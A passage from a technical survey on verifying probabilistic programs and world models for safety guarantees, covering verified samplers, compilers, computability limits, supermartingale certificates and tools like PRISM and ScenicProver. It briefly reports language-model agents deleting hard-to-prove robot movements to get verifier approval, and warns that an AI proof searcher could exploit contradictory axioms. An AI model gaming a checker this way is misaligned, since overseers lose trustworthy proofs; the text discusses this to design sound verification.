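A Zar program can branch, loop, observe, and choose between two commands with a probability that may depend on the program's state. One test program tosses a coin with a 2/3 chance of heads until it lands tails, counts the heads, and conditions on the count being prime. The loop has no fixed limit, and every prime is a possible result.

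Zar replaces each biased choice with fair coin flips. To get "true" with probability 2/3, the sampler reads one random bit and returns "true" if it is 0. Otherwise it reads a second bit, returns "false" if that bit is 1, and starts over if it is 0. The probability of "true" is

```
1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …  =  2/3
```

This is exact, although no floating-point number equals 2/3. The sampler handles observations by rejection sampling.

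Bagnall and colleagues prove that, given fair bits, the sampler's output satisfies any condition with exactly the probability that the program's semantics assigns to it. The theorem applies if the program ends with probability one and its observations have a positive chance of succeeding. If a verifier shows that harm has probability at most 1% in the program, the theorem extends that bound to the sampler.

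A second theorem shows that, as the number of samples grows, the share that satisfy a condition converges to the correct probability, provided the streams of random bits are uniformly distributed in a certain precise sense. In the tests, the bits came from OCaml's standard pseudo-random generator, which can't meet this assumption because it has finitely many internal states and so can produce only finitely many different streams. We can enclose each of these streams in a set so small that all the sets together have probability below one in a million. Streams in a uniformly distributed sequence would rarely fall in those sets, but every stream from the generator does. The theorem therefore rules out errors in the compiled sampler, but not errors caused by too few seeds.

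Zar also gives no guarantee about running time or the number of bits a sample needs. In the prime-number program, runs with more heads take longer, so a script with a time limit would remove some of the larger primes and bias the result.

### Exact noise for private statistics

Mironov's attack worked because floating-point Laplace noise skips some values. SampCert avoids this by drawing integers from the discrete Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an integer z is proportional to e^(−|z|/t). The sampler accepts any positive rational number as the scale t.

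Although e^(−q) is usually irrational, a program can toss a coin with exactly that probability using only fractions. For q between 0 and 1, it tosses coins with probabilities q, q/2, q/3 and so on until one fails. The first k coins all succeed with probability qᵏ/k!, so the probability that the first failure is at an odd-numbered toss is

```
1 − q + q²/2! − q³/3! + …  =  e^(−q)
```

The proofs have to deal with loops that may run for any number of rounds. For example, suppose a loop repeats a trial with success probability t until the first failure, then returns the number of trials. It should return n with probability (1 − t)tⁿ⁻¹. De Medeiros and colleagues define the loop's meaning as the limit of versions cut off after k rounds. They show that n has the right probability once k reaches n + 1, and that further rounds don't change it. They prove that the probabilities add up to 1 only at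 the end, by summing a geometric series. If they had required a total of 1 throughout, they would have needed to recalculate the normalising constant for every cut-off.

The proof also helped with speed. SampCert has two algorithms for Laplace noise, one faster at small scales and the other at large scales. Because they are proved to have the same distribution, the program can switch between them as it runs without affecting any privacy proof. The resulting sampler for discrete Gaussian noise was more than twice as fast as an earlier implementation in the range tested. Diffprivlib's sampler was faster for small standard deviations, but its running time grew in proportion to the standard deviation, while SampCert's stayed roughly constant.

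Amazon Web Services uses these samplers in its differential privacy product. When the paper appeared, Amazon had not deployed SampCert's verified database queries, partly because they are harder to fit into existing software. Amazon translates the samplers into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and from there into Python, so its trusted base includes those translations rather than the 57 lines of C++. The proofs don't cover running time, which could reveal information about the noise.

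### Compiling Stan

Zar and SampCert can't express a deceleration that is uniform over an interval of real numbers. Stan can, but it compiles the program into a function that computes the logarithm of a density, rather than sampling by running the program from top to bottom. A sampling loop then proposes new parameter values and uses the change in density to decide whether to accept them. With enough steps, the accepted values should approximate the posterior.

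ProbCompCert verifies three of the passes that produce the density function. One of them removes limits on parameters, so that the sampling loop can propose any real number. For the car's deceleration b, which lies between 4 and 8, it introduces an unrestricted number x and sets

```
b = 4 + 4·s(x),    where s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))
```

The pass must also multiply the density by 4·s(x)·(1 − s(x)), the rate at which b changes with x. Without this factor, the density would be 1/4 for every real x and the normalising constant would be infinite. With it, the density integrates to 1 and the probability that b < 5 is still 1/4.

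Another pass speeds up the program by dropping constant factors from the density. This is safe if every run loses the same factor, because the factor then cancels. Tassarotti and Tristan found that Stan's reference manual left out this condition. Stan always drops such factors when a program uses the `~` notation for a distribution, and the manual claimed that this gives the same samples as writing out the full density.

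Dropping a constant factor from a density can change a program's result when only one branch drops it. Suppose a program draws w uniformly between 0 and 1. If w is below 1/2, the program describes a measurement with `~ normal(0, 1)`, and otherwise it adds the full logarithm of the same density. Both branches describe the same measurement, so the probability that w is below 1/2 should stay at 1/2. But only the first branch drops the factor 1/√(2π), which makes its weight about 2.5 times too large and raises the probability to 71%. Stan's developers confirmed counterexamples to the manual's claim. ProbCompCert avoids the problem by leaving branches unchanged.

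The theorem states that each verified pass preserves the posterior probability of every box, a set that restricts each parameter to an interval. Together, these probabilities determine the posterior probability of every Borel set. The theorem applies only if the normalising constant exists and isn't zero; otherwise the compiler may produce anything.

The main weakness is the treatment of real numbers. The Coq proof includes axioms under which every real number survives conversion to floating point and back unchanged. There are only finitely many floating-point numbers, so, as Tassarotti and Tristan acknowledge, these axioms "are not true". Coq would accept a proof of anything from contradictory axioms. Tassarotti and Tristan confine the axioms to one module and think it unlikely that anyone would exploit the contradiction by accident. That is reasonable for proofs that people write, but less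 so for proofs found by an AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept. The argument that we need not trust such a system depends on the checker rejecting every false claim.

The theorem also does not cover the samples themselves. Nobody has verified the sampling loop or the code that proposes new values. No formal proof yet connects the three passes to CompCert, the verified C compiler that produces the machine code.

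### Continuous distributions and floating point

Work on verified continuous models goes back at least to *A Verified Compiler for Probability Density Functions* (Eberl, Hölzl and Nipkow, 2015), which presents a compiler, verified in Isabelle, that derives a program's density. However, the compiler's output relies on an operation for numerical integration, and the proof does not cover that arithmetic. De Medeiros and colleagues describe a similar limit in Sato and Minamide's 2025 Isabelle library, which proves privacy for continuous noise but provides no executable samplers.

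*Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* (2026) instead represents real numbers as functions. We can think of such a function as returning as many digits as the program requests. A random number between 0 and 1 then starts with no digits, and the program flips a coin for each one it needs. Whether the braking car collides depends on whether u is below 1/4, which the program can determine from two binary digits. The pedestrian controlled by the doubling map would also behave correctly, because step 60 would just require a few more coin flips. However, this approach is slower, and some comparisons may never finish. For example, a program that compares two equal numbers digit by digit will never find a difference.

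Most simulators will keep using floating-point numbers. There are countably many of these, so SampCert's language could in principle describe a floating-point sampler. But SampCert's proofs usually start from a formula for the exact distribution, and floating-point samplers rarely have one.

But a safety proof doesn't need the two distributions to be equal. Suppose rounding changes the car's simulated stopping distance by at most a billionth of a metre. Every simulated collision then has an exact stopping distance greater than 10 m minus a billionth of a metre. The simulated collision probability can therefore exceed the model's by at most about 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a similar argument gives a lower bound. This method works only when errors stay small, so it fails for chaotic models.

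### What test runs can establish

Even without a theorem, a developer can compare the simulator with the value that the proof gives for the model. Hoeffding's inequality shows how many independent runs this takes. If harm has probability p in the simulator, then after n runs

```
P( |share of harmful runs − p| ≥ ε )  ≤  2·exp(−2nε²)
```

Estimating p to within 0.001 with 99% confidence takes about 2.65 million runs. Larger errors take far fewer runs to find. For the bug that lowered every deceleration by 1, about 170 runs are enough to distinguish the simulated collision probability of 1/2 from the proved 1/4, even though the simulated stops matched the track data.

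Checking many events at once adds relatively little to the number of runs needed. With 1,000 events chosen in advance, 6.1 million runs give the same accuracy for all of them together. Reducing the error by a factor of ten, however, takes 100 times as many runs.

The probability of rare harm is even harder to bound. If n runs produce no harm, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a billion therefore takes about three billion harmless runs, or about 5,700 years of computer time at one minute per run.

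Small biases can also go unnoticed. For example, a program might simulate a die by dividing a random 16-bit number by 6 and using the remainder. Since 65,536 isn't a multiple of 6, the remainders 0 to 3 are slightly too likely. Their total probability is too high by about 0.00002, an excess that reaches two standard errors only after about two billion rolls. Bagnall and colleagues tested their samplers with 100,000 samples, which by Hoeffding's bound determines a probability only to within about 0.005. Tassarotti and Tristan cite the case of Stan, whose versions 2.10 to 2.13 gave slightly biased estimates for almost every program. More than six months passed before anyone noticed.

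Testing is enough when the model is fixed, the harmful event is known in advance and the tolerated risk is much larger than the sampling error. It also checks the real random generator and arithmetic, which the theorems idealise. The developer needs a theorem when the harm is extremely rare, when somebody can choose the event after studying the program, as an attacker does with the last digits of a private statistic, or when a compiler has to work for programs not yet written.

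### When a language model writes the semantics

All of these theorems start from a semantics that experts wrote by hand. Most existing software has no formal semantics, and a language model could write one much faster than experts can. Wu, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tried this in *MAGS* for non-probabilistic code. People write a small core logic for each domain, including its main safety properties. Language-model agents then read the official documentation and describe in Dafny what each library function does. Other agents translate programs into Dafny and repair them until the verifier accepts them.

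The semantics gets three checks. A language-model critic reviews every specification, people audit a random 20% of them, and the verifier must accept three safe test programs and reject three unsafe ones. The semantics is then frozen so the agents can't weaken it to make a proof easier.

These checks can easily miss an error. If a large library contains three wrong specifications, an audit of a random 20% of the library misses all three about half the time, even if the auditors recognise every error they see. Six test programs can exercise only a small part of the library.

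The verifier accepted a final version of all 220 programs in the evaluation. However, only 82 of the 100 terminal scripts passed independent security tests. The 18 failures mostly involved privileged access and concurrency, whose effects the semantics didn't fully describe. All 20 robot-arm programs passed their safety checks, but at first none performed as well as the original program. The agents had often removed movements that were hard to prove safe. After success conditions were added to the repair process, 11 of the 20 preserved performance.

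Relying on documentation is also risky. Agents that took their semantics from the Stan manual could have copied its error about constant factors.

A probabilistic semantics could contain errors that are just as easy to overlook. In Stan, the second argument of `normal(0, 4)` is a standard deviation. If a language model described it as a variance, the probability of a result above 8 would be about 0.003% under the semantics instead of 2.3%, and a verifier could approve a dangerous system. A simple test would help here, because 200 independent draws from the real distribution have a 99% chance of including at least one result above 8.

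## Can a verifier compute an upper bound on the probability of harm?

Even a semantics without errors only determines the probability of harm. The verifier still has to compute that probability or an upper bound on it. Lower bounds are easier to find, because the verifier can improve them by running more of the program. But a safety proof needs an upper bound, and no algorithm can find good upper bounds for every program.

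### Runs that haven't ended yet

Suppose that in each minute a car trip ends safely with probability 0.1, ends in a crash with probability 0.001, and otherwise continues. A verifier can follow every sequence of random choices for ten minutes and add up the probabilities of those that end in a crash. The total is 0.65%, which is a lower bound on the probability of a crash because later crashes can only add to it. As the verifier follows longer sequences, the bound rises towards the true value of 0.99%.

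An upper bound has to assume that the 34% of trips still under way after ten minutes could all end in a crash, which puts it at 35.1%. After 100 minutes hardly any trips are still under way, so the risk must lie between 0.9901% and 0.9925%.

Suppose harm occurs exactly when an ordinary program without random choices halts. The probability of harm is then 1 if the program halts and 0 if it runs forever. If the program halts, a verifier can find out by running it and waiting. If it runs forever, a proof that the probability of harm is below 1/2 has to show that the program never halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can recognise every program that never halts.

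*On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) establishes exactly how much harder it is to confirm upper bounds than lower bounds. The risk is above q if, after some number of steps, the probability of harm found so far exceeds q. It is below q if there is some margin δ such that the probability found so far stays below q − δ after every number of steps. The second condition has an extra "every", which no finite amount of running can check. Confirming lower bounds is Σ₁-complete and confirming upper bounds is Σ₂-complete, which means that each is as hard as any problem of its logical form. Even a hypothetical device that answered every question about halting could not decide, in general, whether an upper bound holds.

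The theorem about upper bounds concerns expected values, but another construction in the same paper gives the same result for probabilities. A program picks an input for an ordinary program Q at random, giving every input a positive probability, and then runs Q on it. If we count finishing as harm, the probability of harm is below 1 exactly when Q runs forever on at least one input. Deciding whether such an input exists is Σ₂-complete too.

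These results apply to programs that toss coins with rational probabilities, store rational numbers of any size and may loop, but contain no observations and no open choices. They rule out a single algorithm that works for all such programs, but not a proof about a particular driving model. A computer with limited memory has finitely many states, so an algorithm can in principle compute its probabilities. This helps little in practice, because 100 bits of memory already allow about 10³⁰ states.

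### What a termination proof adds

If a program ends with probability 1, the share of unfinished runs shrinks to zero, so the upper bounds converge to the true risk, as the lower bounds do. Each upper bound is valid even without a termination proof. The proof guarantees that the bounds will eventually get as close to the true risk as the verifier needs, but it doesn't limit how long this takes. For example, a fair random walk that starts at 1 and stops at 0 ends with probability 1, but the unfinished share takes about 640 billion steps to fall below one in a million.

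Termination with probability 1 is itself hard to establish. For ordinary programs, deciding whether a program halts on every input is harder than deciding whether it halts on one. Kaminski and Katoen show that deciding termination with probability 1 is as hard for one input as for all inputs, because a probabilistic program can pick its input at random. A developer can avoid the problem by adding a time limit to the model, but the bound then covers harm only up to that limit.

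Termination removes the asymmetry between lower and upper bounds only because a probability can't exceed 1. Kaminski and Katoen construct a program that ends with probability 1 but whose expected result is as hard to bound from above as before. It draws i and k by counting coin tosses, so that each value has probability 2^−(i+1) or 2^−(k+1). It runs an ordinary program Q on its i-th input and returns 2^(k+1) if Q halts after exactly k steps, and 0 otherwise. The factor 2^(k+1) cancels the probability of drawing k, so each input on which Q halts adds 2^−(i+1) to the expected result. The total is 1 if Q halts on every input and less than 1 if it doesn't. However long the verifier has been running, rare runs that it hasn't yet seen could still add significantly to the expected result. This is another reason to keep specifications between 0 and 1, as Definition B.1 does.

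### Conditioning on exact data

Observations can make a probability uncomputable even when every run ends. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, construct a model that a computer can easily sample but can't condition. The model first picks a random number N, which selects the N-th program in a list of all programs. It then draws a number X between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time. Each digit is a fair coin toss, except that if program N halts after exactly k steps, digit k is 0 with probability 2/3. The sampler can draw digit k by running program N for k steps, so it can draw every digit even if program N never halts.

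If program N never halts, X has density 1 everywhere. If it halts, the density is 4/3 or 2/3, depending on the biased digit. An algorithm that computed the probability of each N given the exact value of X could determine whether any program halts by comparing its probability with that of a program known to run forever, after adjusting for their different starting probabilities. No algorithm can do that for every program, so no algorithm can compute these conditional probabilities.

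More generally, an approximation to the full model determines nothing about the risk given one exact reading. Suppose a model gives the exact reading 2 m probability zero. Add a component, with probability one in a billion, in which the reading is always exactly 2 m and harm always follows. No event's probability changes by more than one in a billion, but the risk given a reading of exactly 2 m becomes 100%. Ackerman and colleagues use this idea to prove a stronger theorem. For any program that outputs only true facts about conditional distributions, they can rewrite a given model so that the program never outputs anything informative about the rewritten model.

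Most sensor models avoid this difficulty. Conditioning is computable if the data are discrete, as they are for a digital instrument, or if the model has a computable conditional density. It is also computable if the reading contains independent noise with a computable, bounded density, even when conditioning on the noiseless value would not be. Even when conditioning is computable, it can be slow. Cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and reversing one amounts to conditioning a distribution over finitely many input strings on the function's output.

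### Models that run forever

Many world models can run forever. Suppose a number starts at 0 and at each step goes up by 1 with probability 1/3 or down by 1 with probability 2/3. Harm occurs if it ever reaches 10. The number tends to fall, so most runs never cause harm. But it can still climb to 10 from any lower value, so the verifier can't count any run as safe after finitely many steps. The lower bound converges to about 0.1%, while the upper bound from running the model stays at 100%.

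This walk lacks decisiveness, a property that Bouyer and colleagues describe. A system is decisive for a set B if, with probability 1, a run either reaches B or reaches a state from which the probability of ever reaching B is zero. After n steps, a verifier can add up the probabilities of the runs that have reached B, which gives a lower bound on the risk. It can also add up the probabilities of the runs that have become safe, and 1 minus that sum is an upper bound. As n grows, the two bounds converge to the same number exactly when the system is decisive.

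Bouyer and colleagues prove that the general problem is undecidable for hybrid systems, even when the variables grow at constant whole-number rates and the switching conditions are simple linear comparisons. The waiting times have continuous distributions, so the result doesn't depend on one perfectly timed run. The systems in the proof simulate a computer and reach a target set with probability 1 or 0, depending on whether the computer halts. Therefore, no algorithm can compute the probability of reaching a target set to within 0.49 for all such systems, although always answering 1/2 would be accurate to within 0.5.

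They also identify a class of decisive hybrid systems, in which every cycle of switches includes one that redraws all the continuous variables at once from a distribution that doesn't depend on their old values. Redrawing each variable at a different switch isn't enough. A verifier can compute the risk for these systems to any accuracy if the formulas for the motion and the switches meet further conditions and it can approximate finitely many basic probabilities. Few physical systems meet the main condition, though. For example, a car's position and speed depend on their earlier values for the whole trip.

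### Supermartingale certificates

For the drifting walk, a short argument gives the upper bound that running the model can't. Let

```
V(x) = 2^(x − 10)
```

From any x, the expected value of V after the next step is

```
⅓ · 2^(x − 9) + ⅔ · 2^(x − 11)  =  (⅔ + ⅓) · 2^(x − 10)  =  V(x)
```

V is 1 at the harmful value 10 and never negative. If the walk stops when it reaches 10, the expected value of V after any number of steps is still V(0) = 2^−10. Runs that have reached 10 contribute their probability to this expected value, and the other runs contribute at least zero. The probability of harm within n steps is therefore at most 2^−10 for every n, so the probability of ever reaching 10 is at most 1/1,024, which is also its exact value.

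In general, a supermartingale certificate is a function V on the states that satisfies three conditions:

- V is at least 0 everywhere.
- V is at least 1 in every harmful state.
- From every state that isn't harmful, the expected value of V after the next step is at most its current value.

The probability of ever reaching a harmful state is then at most the value of V at the starting state. The proof is the same as for the walk and doesn't require the model to terminate or be decisive.

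The semantics has to define the expected values in the third condition, so the model's steps must form a kernel and V must be measurable. Since the first condition makes V nonnegative, its expected value always exists, though it may be infinite, in which case the third condition fails. The theorem is false without the first condition. For a fair random walk that starts at 0, with harm at 10, V(x) = x/10 has a constant expected value and equals 1 at 10, but it is negative below 0. Since V is 0 at the start, the theorem would give harm a probability of 0, but the walk reaches 10 with probability 1.

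Certificates can also cover choices that the model leaves open. If the third condition holds for every choice available in each state, the bound holds for every measurable scheduler, so the verifier doesn't have to find the worst one. Suppose the developer of the drifting walk knows only that the probability of a step up is at most 34%. The original V no longer satisfies the condition, because at 34% its expected value grows by 1% per step. But V(x) = 1.9^(x − 10) satisfies it for any probability up to 1/2.9, or about 34.5%, even if the probability changes from step to step. With this V, the bound rises from 0.098% to 0.163%.

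Checking the walk's certificate takes one line of algebra, but finding a certificate is usually harder. A common method fixes a form for V, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and uses a solver to find coefficients that satisfy the conditions. If the solver finds none, the system may still be safe.

Researchers have also trained neural networks to serve as V. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) trains a controller together with a certificate that it will reach a target and avoid unsafe states with at least a given probability. A separate check divides the state space into small cells, tests points in them, and extends the results to all the points in between by using a limit on how fast the network's output can change. Any failures become new training data. The guarantee comes from the check, so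 the network doesn't have to be trustworthy. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Other certificates cover temporal logic. In *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024), Abate, Giacobbe and Roy give certificates that an omega-regular property holds with probability 1. One such property is that every request for the driver to take over is eventually followed by a takeover. For this property, V must fall by a fixed amount on average at each step while a request is waiting. It may rise by a limited amount when a takeover happens, and otherwise it must not rise on average. Since V can't fall below 0, the probability that a request waits forever is 0. Their 2025 paper, *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, extends the approach to properties that hold with a probability below 1.

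### Bounds from intervals of random draws

A verifier can also compute bounds by running a program on whole ranges of random numbers. In the braking program, one random number u between 0 and 1 determines the deceleration, 4 + 4u, and the car collides if u is below 1/4. If the verifier splits the range of u into ten equal intervals, the first two always lead to a collision, the third may or may not, and the other seven never do. The probability of a collision is therefore between 0.2 and 0.3. With 1,000 intervals, it is between 0.249 and 0.25.

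*Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) presents GuBPI, a tool based on this idea. For each combination of intervals, interval arithmetic gives a range for the program's result and a range for the weight of its runs. The verifier gets a lower bound on an event's weight by counting only the combinations that certainly lead to the event, each at its lowest weight, and an upper bound by counting every combination that might lead to it, each at its highest weight.

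The resulting lower bounds aren't a probability measure. With ten intervals, the lower bound is 0.2 for a collision and 0.7 for stopping in time, but 1 for "either", because the uncertain interval counts towards neither event on its own. A verifier can get a valid upper bound of 0.3 on the probability of a collision by subtracting the lower bound for stopping in time, 0.7, from 1. Subtracting the upper bound for stopping in time, 0.8, would instead give the lower bound of 0.2 for a collision.

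Bounds on weights also give bounds on the posterior. In the earlier example, the risk was 1/7 after an inspection showed that the car can brake at 4.5 m/s² or more. With ten intervals, the colliding runs weigh at most 0.2 and the safe runs at least 0.7, so the risk is at most 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7), or about 22%. More intervals bring this bound closer to 1/7.

In a program with recursion, the number of random draws may have no limit, so finitely many combinations can't cover every run in detail. GuBPI uses a type system to infer ranges for the result and weight of the rest of the program without running it. Beutner and colleagues prove that the bounds are always valid and that, under mild conditions, some countable set of interval combinations gives bounds as tight as desired. That set may be infinite, and a verifier can process only a finite part of it, so this is consistent with the hardness results.

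The main example in the GuBPI paper is a pedestrian who is lost on a long road, between 0 and 3 km from home. The pedestrian repeatedly walks a random distance of up to 1 km in a random direction until they reach home, where a step counter shows a total of 1.1 km, with a standard error of 0.1 km. The task is to infer the starting point. Importance sampling in Anglican and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in Pyro gave clearly different answers. GuBPI's bounds ruled out the Pyro result and were consistent with the Anglican one. Exact methods couldn't be used to check the two answers because they don't apply to recursive programs.

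The computation this approach requires grows quickly. Ten draws with ten intervals each give ten billion combinations, and the number of paths through a program can also grow exponentially. Beutner and colleagues say that GuBPI generally struggles with models that have many random variables, and consider it most useful for testing inference software. A driving simulator that draws thousands of random numbers is far too large for this approach unless the developer first proves a bound on a much coarser model. Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024) continue this line of work for discrete programs in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*.

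### When a model checker stops too early

In a finite model, every probability is computable, but a model checker can still return a wrong one. The usual algorithm, value iteration, starts with a risk of 0 in every state that isn't harmful. It then repeatedly updates each state's risk from those of its successors until the estimates hardly change. These estimates are lower bounds that converge to the true probabilities, but they may still be far below them when the algorithm stops.

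Suppose that at each step a system fails with probability one in ten million, shuts down safely with the same probability, and otherwise continues. By symmetry, the probability that it eventually fails is 1/2. The first update raises the computed risk from 0 to one in ten million. If the algorithm stops when a change is below one in a million, it stops after this update with an answer that is too low by a factor of five million. Measuring the change relative to the current value helps, but the algorithm still stops after about 900,000 updates with an answer of about 8%.

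Interval iteration, which Haddad and Monmege analyse in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (2018), corrects this by computing a second sequence from above. It gives a risk of 0 to the states that can't reach harm and starts all the others at 1. The algorithm stops only when the upper and lower numbers are close together. This can take many updates, about 69 million in the example for an accuracy of one in a million. Solving the equation for the risk directly would be much faster here.

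Choices that the model leaves open can stop the upper bound from falling to the true risk. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb can wait or cross, and waiting leaves the state unchanged. If the upper bound starts at 1, it stays there, because each update uses the worst available choice and waiting always carries over the current value. The true risk may be far lower, since waiting forever never leads to an accident. Interval iteration therefore first merges each group of states in which a scheduler could stay forever, and removes the choices that only lead back into the group.

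Rounding each update to the nearest floating-point number can still invalidate the result, because the upper number can end up below the true risk. Rounding the upper numbers up and the lower numbers down prevents this. In the example, the system runs for five million steps on average, so rounding errors of about 10^−16 per update can widen the final interval by roughly a billionth, but the interval still contains the true risk.

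Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*. Their Isabelle proof covers every step from the mathematical definition of the model to low-level code with directed rounding, and the code is competitive in speed with existing tools. The proof starts from a finite model, so the translation from a modelling language into states and probabilities must still be trusted without proof.

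### Verifiers that keep refining their answer

Interval iteration is an anytime algorithm, meaning that it has a usable answer whenever someone stops it. Definition B.1 allows such verifiers, but the inclusion in its footnote must be reversed for their answers to narrow.

Ideally, the intervals in a safety proof would always contain the true risk and would shrink to a single number. Even with the inclusion reversed, no algorithm can guarantee both for all programs, because it would then eventually confirm every valid upper bound, which Kaminski and Katoen proved impossible. A verifier should therefore ensure that every interval contains the true risk, even if some intervals don't shrink to a single number. For a program that might run forever, the interval may stay as wide as 0.001 to 1 until somebody supplies a certificate.

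When the intervals do shrink to the true risk, the verifier can approve the system once the upper end is below the tolerated risk, or reject it once the lower end is above. This takes longer the closer the true risk is to the tolerated risk, and if the two are equal, the verifier may never decide.

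## Which existing semantics are used in practical verification?

Most verification tools engineers use today avoid the hardest of these problems by working with finite models. Other semantics can describe more of a realistic driving model, but fewer tools use them.

### Six families

A finite Markov model lists the possible states and the probability of each transition between them. Every set of states is an event, and a scheduler resolves any nondeterministic choices. The modeller has to replace continuous quantities, such as speed and position, with finitely many values.

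An expectation-based semantics starts from a function on the final states, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and works backwards through the program to compute the function's expected value from each initial state. If a braking command works with probability 0.9, the value before the command is 0.9 times the value after success plus 0.1 times the value after failure. For a loop, a function that doesn't grow on average in one pass gives an upper bound on the expected value, much like a supermartingale certificate.

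S-finite kernels cover continuous draws and scores and justify reordering independent lines, but they don't cover programs that pass functions as values. Quasi-Borel spaces cover these programs because they are defined by permitted random elements instead of events.

A domain-theoretic semantics defines recursion as a limit of approximations. If a car retries a faulty sensor until it works, for example, the first approximation covers runs without a retry, the next covers runs with at most one, and so on. Vákár, Kammar and Staton combined this idea with quasi-Borel spaces in *A Domain Theory for Statistical Probabilistic Programming* (2019), so a single language can have continuous draws, scores, functions as values and recursion.

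Imprecise-probability semantics give each program a set of distributions. They either use convex sets or give each unknown a name.

| Family | Continuous variables | Recursion | Functions as values | Conditioning | Knightian uncertainty | Proof assistants | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite Markov models | No | Loops over finitely many states | No | Limited | Yes | Isabelle | PRISM, Storm, Modest |
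| Expectation-based | Rarely | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Isabelle, Rocq | Caesar |
| S-finite kernels | Yes | Loops | No | Yes | No | Isabelle, Rocq | SafeStan and SafePyMC, for their rules |
| Quasi-Borel spaces | Yes | With added domain theory | Yes | Yes | No | Isabelle | LazyPPL |
| Domain-theoretic | In some versions | Yes | Yes | In some versions | In some versions | Rocq, for discrete programs | None in regular use |
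| Imprecise probability | Not in IMP | Not in IMP | Not in IMP | Yes | Yes | Rocq, for convex sets | IMP |

A world model with continuous motion, learned functions and unpredictable people would need a "yes" in nearly every column, and no family has that.

### Tools in regular use

PRISM, Storm and the Modest Toolset compute probabilities automatically once someone has written a model. PRISM has its own small language, which builds models from modules with bounded variables. Storm reads this language and several others, and can calculate with exact fractions. Modest's language can also describe clocks and continuous motion. The toolset includes ProHVer, which Fränzle and colleagues used to bound the train's crash risk, so the final calculation for a model with these features is still done on a finite model.

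*A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs* introduced Caesar, which can verify programs with unbounded variables. The user usually has to supply an invariant for each loop, which an automatic solver then checks. For example, PRISM would need a lower limit to model the number that drifts downwards from 0 and causes harm if it reaches 10. Caesar wouldn't need one, but its user would have to think of an invariant such as 2^(x − 10), where x is the number.

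### Formalisations in proof assistants

Hirata, Minamide and Sato's *Semantic Foundations of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs in Isabelle/HOL* (2023) formalises both s-finite kernels and quasi-Borel spaces. Users can write a program with functions and conditioning directly as an Isabelle term, and an automatic procedure checks that it has a meaning in the semantics. The verified examples are short statistical programs. Kohlen and colleagues' interval iteration for finite models is the Isabelle result closest to everyday use, and it is competitive in speed with unverified tools.

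*Semantics of Probabilistic Programs using s-Finite Kernels in Coq* (Affeldt, Cohen and Saito, 2023) formalises s-finite kernels in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. One of its examples is a program by Staton that infers whether it is the weekend from the number of buses that pass in an hour. The program draws the type of day, chooses the matching bus rate, observes four buses and returns the type of day. The result is a 78% chance that it is the weekend. An earlier project by Affeldt and others formalises convex sets of distributions, so Rocq is one of the few proof assistants with a machine-checked semantics for both probabilistic and nondeterministic choice.

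Lean's library Mathlib contains kernels and the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which assigns probabilities to infinite runs. Amazon already uses SampCert's verified samplers, but a sampler for one named distribution is far smaller than a model of a driving scenario.

### Driving scenarios in ScenicProver

Scenic comes closer to the world models that GS AI needs. A Scenic program defines a distribution over starting scenes and describes how cars and pedestrians behave, and an external simulator computes what happens. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such simulations with Lean proofs.

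The user splits a system into components and gives each one a contract, which consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G. A run satisfies the contract if G holds or A fails. The tool then collects a lower bound on the probability of satisfying each contract, from one of three sources:

- A Lean proof that every possible run satisfies the contract gives probability 1.
- Simulation gives a Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence bound for a proportion.
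- The user can assume a probability, for instance from a manufacturer's data sheet.

If two contracts hold with probability at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, whether or not the components fail independently. The tool also multiplies the confidence levels of the pieces of evidence, which assumes that the evidence is independent, but this assumption makes little difference. Two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined confidence of 99.8001% with independence and 99.8% without it.

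A new rule, the weak merge, lets the tool skip simulating cases that a proof already covers. For example, if a proof covers sunny weather and the tool draws a sunny starting scene, it can count the run as a success without simulating it and use the time to simulate rainy scenes.

Vin and colleagues tried this on a car's emergency braking system and a drone that flies along a wall in wind. The car takes the median of distance readings from a radar, a laser and a camera, and brakes fully if that median is too small. Each analysis used eight hours of simulation.

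| | Emergency braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Proved in Lean | The throttle filter brakes when the measured distance is too short; the component contracts imply the system contract | The position filter and controllers meet their contracts; the component contracts imply the system contract |
| Tested | Distance measurement outside the sensors' rated conditions (65% of scenes) | The whole drone outside the rated conditions (47% of scenes) |
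| Assumed | Accurate radar and laser in rated conditions; an exact speedometer; full braking works with probability at least 99% | Accurate position sensors and limited deviation from commands in rated conditions |
| Lower bound without the sensor guarantees | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Lower bound with them | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The drone never failed in simulation, so the upper bound on its failure probability depends only on the number of runs. Testing alone completed 1,752 runs. With the proof, the tool simulated 1,738 runs and counted another 1,980 as successes without simulating them, which roughly halved the bound. At the same speed, getting the bound below one in a million would take about 3.6 years of computing with testing alone and 1.7 years with the proof.

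#### What the bounds leave out

The Lean proofs contain no probabilities because they concern every possible run. They cover only a loop-free fragment of Scenic with arithmetic and functions such as minimum and maximum. Vin and colleagues define a trace's probability as the product of its steps' probabilities, then sum the probabilities of all traces that satisfy a contract. If a scenario has continuous draws, every trace has probability zero, so the sum is also zero. Kernels would fix the definition, and the confidence bounds would still hold as long as each contract defines an event.

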